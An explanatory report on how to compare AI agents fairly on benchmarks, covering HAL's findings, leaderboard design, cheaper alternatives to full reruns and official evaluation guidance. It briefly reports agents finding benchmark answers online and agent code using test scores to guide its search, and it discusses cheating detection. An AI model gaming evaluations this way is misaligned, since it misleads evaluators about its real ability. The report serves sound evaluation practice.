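The team found problems in the logs that were not visible in the scores. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's answers online. A scaffold distributed with a customer service benchmark contained examples from the test itself. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and removed the scaffold from the results. On three benchmarks, agents encountered a fault such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, although some of those tasks might have failed anyway.

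Kapoor and colleagues couldn't control several conditions. Providers replaced models and changed their interfaces during the study, and one interface change by OpenAI broke several scaffolds. The measured running times may also be unrepresentative, because so many parallel runs could exceed the providers' rate limits and have to wait. The team also couldn't afford to run every combination. They estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost $20,000, half as much as the whole study, so they used Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

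Princeton University's HAL website now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models to focus on measuring reliability, including how consistent and robust agents are. In March 2026, Princeton researchers shared their reliability findings with NIST in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). HAL's top entries are still models from 2025. Researchers who want to compare newer agents can use HAL's public software but must pay for the runs themselves.

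### The Open Agent Leaderboard

The *Open Agent Leaderboard* compares agents across different environments without tuning them for any particular one. The study behind it, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) by Bandel and colleagues, compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. Connecting code lets each agent's original software work with each benchmark without helping it solve the tasks. Like HAL, the leaderboard plots accuracy against cost.

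The Open Agent Leaderboard is more useful to someone who wants a single assistant for many kinds of work. Someone with one well-defined job may also want to look at specialised agents, which usually did better than general ones in HAL's direct comparisons. That advantage may not last, since Claude Code, a general coding agent, later beat HAL's specialised scaffold on CORE-Bench. HAL's three best results on GAIA also come from its general-purpose scaffold.

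Even when a leaderboard runs every agent unchanged, the connecting code can suit one agent better than another, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* showed how much this code can affect a score. A surprisingly low score may therefore come from the connecting code, and the failed runs are the place to check for this.

### When a full rerun costs too much

Few researchers can afford to rerun every rival on every task. They have four cheaper options, listed from strongest to weakest.

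| Option | Claim it supports | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the strongest baseline on all tasks | The new agent beats this rival under these conditions | Another rival might have done better |
| Rerun the baselines on a fixed subset | The new agent beats these rivals on these tasks | The result may differ on the other tasks |
| Run the new agent under a baseline's published conditions | The new agent beats the rival's published score under the conditions reported for it | Unreported conditions may differ |
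| Print borrowed scores separately | The new agent's score is higher or lower than scores from other conditions | Any of the differences could explain the gap |

The strongest baseline on a leaderboard may not be the strongest when run with a new model. Researchers can first try two or three leading baselines on practice tasks to help choose which one to rerun in full. The final claim should name that baseline, because the experiment doesn't show that the new agent beats the others.

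Researchers who rerun several rivals on a subset should choose the tasks before seeing any results, preferably at random within each level of difficulty. With 15 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions and three seeds, each agent needs 1,080 GPU-hours instead of 5,400. However, under the assumptions used earlier for two scaffolds with the same model, the smallest gap that can be reliably detected rises from about 7.5 points to about 17. A subset is therefore good enough for finding large differences but not for ranking close rivals. The International Network treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

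If a rival agent's code is private, researchers can run their own agent under the rival's published conditions. To compare a new agent with ML-Master, for example, they could run it with DeepSeek-R1 for 12 hours per competition on one A100. Three seeds on all 75 competitions would take 2,700 GPU-hours, half the total for 24-hour runs. MLE-bench entrants also publish grading reports, so researchers could compare the two agents on each competition. The comparison is weaker if the provider has changed or withdrawn the old model, or if the rival's record leaves out details such as reasoning effort.

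The order in the table has exceptions. Matching the setup of a well-documented baseline on all 75 competitions may give better evidence than rerunning the baseline on ten, especially if the model's weights are public.

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* shows how to print borrowed scores without treating them as matched. Its table of Lite results has three groups:

- official leaderboard scores, which the paper uses only as context;
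- OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, which the team ran in its own setup as a reference;
- AiScientist and rival agents running the same model, with one H20 GPU and 24 hours per competition.

The paper calculates AiScientist's main leads only within the last group. AiScientist also beat Codex by 13.64 points, or nine medals in 66 runs, but that result compares complete systems because both the model and the scaffold differ.

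Separate groups don't remove every problem. AiScientist's lead over its strongest rival was much wider with GLM-5 than with Gemini-3-Flash, but the rival was ML-Master 2.0 with GLM-5 and LoongFlow with Gemini-3-Flash. The team ran each of these rivals with only one of the two models, so the wider lead with GLM-5 may reflect a weaker rival as well as the change of model. LoongFlow's public code had also used test scores to guide its search, so readers need to know which version the team ran.

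The choice of borrowed scores also affects the size of the reported lead. AiScientist's 81.82% beats the best official result in the paper's table, 77.27%, by 4.55 points. However, the leaderboard's main table also had entries at 80.30%, which AiScientist beats by 1.5 points, or one medal in 66 runs. Authors who borrow scores should include the highest ones they can find and give the date they copied them.

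Cost limits how many evaluations even careful teams can run. The same paper reports that one full evaluation on the 20 tasks of PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, costs about $832 with its grading setup. Running three agents with three seeds each would cost almost $7,500. Authors who can't afford reruns and must rely on scores from other papers can still publish a useful result. They can also test their method by removing one part of their own agent, which may cost less than rerunning other agents.

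### Equal conditions or disclosure on a leaderboard

Leaderboard organisers can require every entrant to use the same conditions, or they can accept different conditions and disclose them in columns.

Equal conditions make close scores much easier to interpret. Those conditions are most convincing when the organiser runs the tests, as HAL's team did, or at least keeps the answers secret. NIST's AITE programme takes the second approach. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST will provide common data, metrics and scoring, and developers won't have access to the test datasets. The programme starts with models that process images and text, so it doesn't yet compare agents.

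Most teams on MLE-bench's main table didn't use the recommended GPU, so a strict hardware rule would also have excluded them unless they had rented different machines. At the earlier A100 rate of $24 to $85 per GPU-day, renting one for three seeds on all 75 competitions costs $5,400 to about $19,000, before model fees. Any fixed machine also favours some designs. A one-GPU rule would hide most of the advantage of AIRA2's parallel search, while an eight-GPU rule would favour teams that can afford to develop agents on eight GPUs.

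Open entry rules let a small team use the machine it has, but they also let a larger team raise its score by spending more. A hardware column shows readers that two entries used different machines, but not which agent would have scored higher on the same one. Few rows match on model, machine, running time and outside knowledge, because so many combinations are possible.

Disclosure also depends on entrants answering honestly and completely. Of the 13 main MLE-bench entries without a complete public implementation, eight had partial code or other files, and five had neither code nor a technical report. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise. Every disclosure column, not only the one for test scores, should therefore separate what outsiders have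 verified from what entrants have only declared.

Closed commercial agents are difficult under either system. An organiser can buy access and set a time limit, but often can't inspect the hardware or the model calls on the company's servers. Running the agent also sends the hidden tasks to the company. Excluding these agents would make the leaderboard less useful to buyers, who may be choosing among them. A separate label for closed systems would keep them on the leaderboard without suggesting that outsiders had checked how they work.

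A research leaderboard for agents should probably fix the tasks, the grader and the ban on test-set feedback, but only require entrants to disclose their hardware, running time and outside knowledge. Entries that used test scores would keep their separate ranking. This is consistent with the International Network's advice that evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but that the purpose should determine how far they standardise the conditions for producing them.

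Organisers could also rerun the top few entries. Running three agents once each on 15 MLE-bench competitions would take 1,080 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $1,100 to $3,800 to rent at the same prices. These reruns would reveal an agent that didn't work or scored far below its published result. They would be too few to confirm a lead of a few points, and could easily miss a 10-point gain from test-set feedback, so organisers still need to keep the answers away from entrants.

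### Guidance from public institutions

Official guidance now covers much of what to report, but less of how to compare agents. NIST's January 2026 draft applies to both language models and agent systems and has a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST accepted comments until the end of March, and the International Network's July guide still cites the draft. NIST's *New Report* introduces a separate publication on using statistical models to analyse benchmark results.

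UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the July guide as the Network's first. The guide deals mainly with automated question-and-answer tests and formally excludes agents, although many of its practices apply to them. For questions about scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability, the International Network refers readers to NIST's draft, METR's example protocol and other research. The Network also notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate internal and external validity.

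The guide recommends running small trials before the full evaluation and comparing the early results with published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. The guide's glossary describes preregistration as best practice, with researchers writing down and approving their experiments before collecting data. For agent comparisons, the plan should include the list of baselines, the selection rule and how failed runs will be treated, since researchers can easily change these after seeing the scores.

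In separate advice on cheating, NIST recommends putting clear rules in the task instructions and reviewing the logs. It also suggests using AI tools to help people read large numbers of logs. The International Network adds that evaluators should check these tools against human judgements on a sample.

Many evaluations do not follow these recommendations. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, reports that audits of widely used agent benchmarks often find leaked data, unreliable graders and missing statistical tests. The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. They could sensibly start by recording the model, provider, code version and selection rule, which costs almost nothing, whereas more seeds and reruns can cost thousands of dollars.
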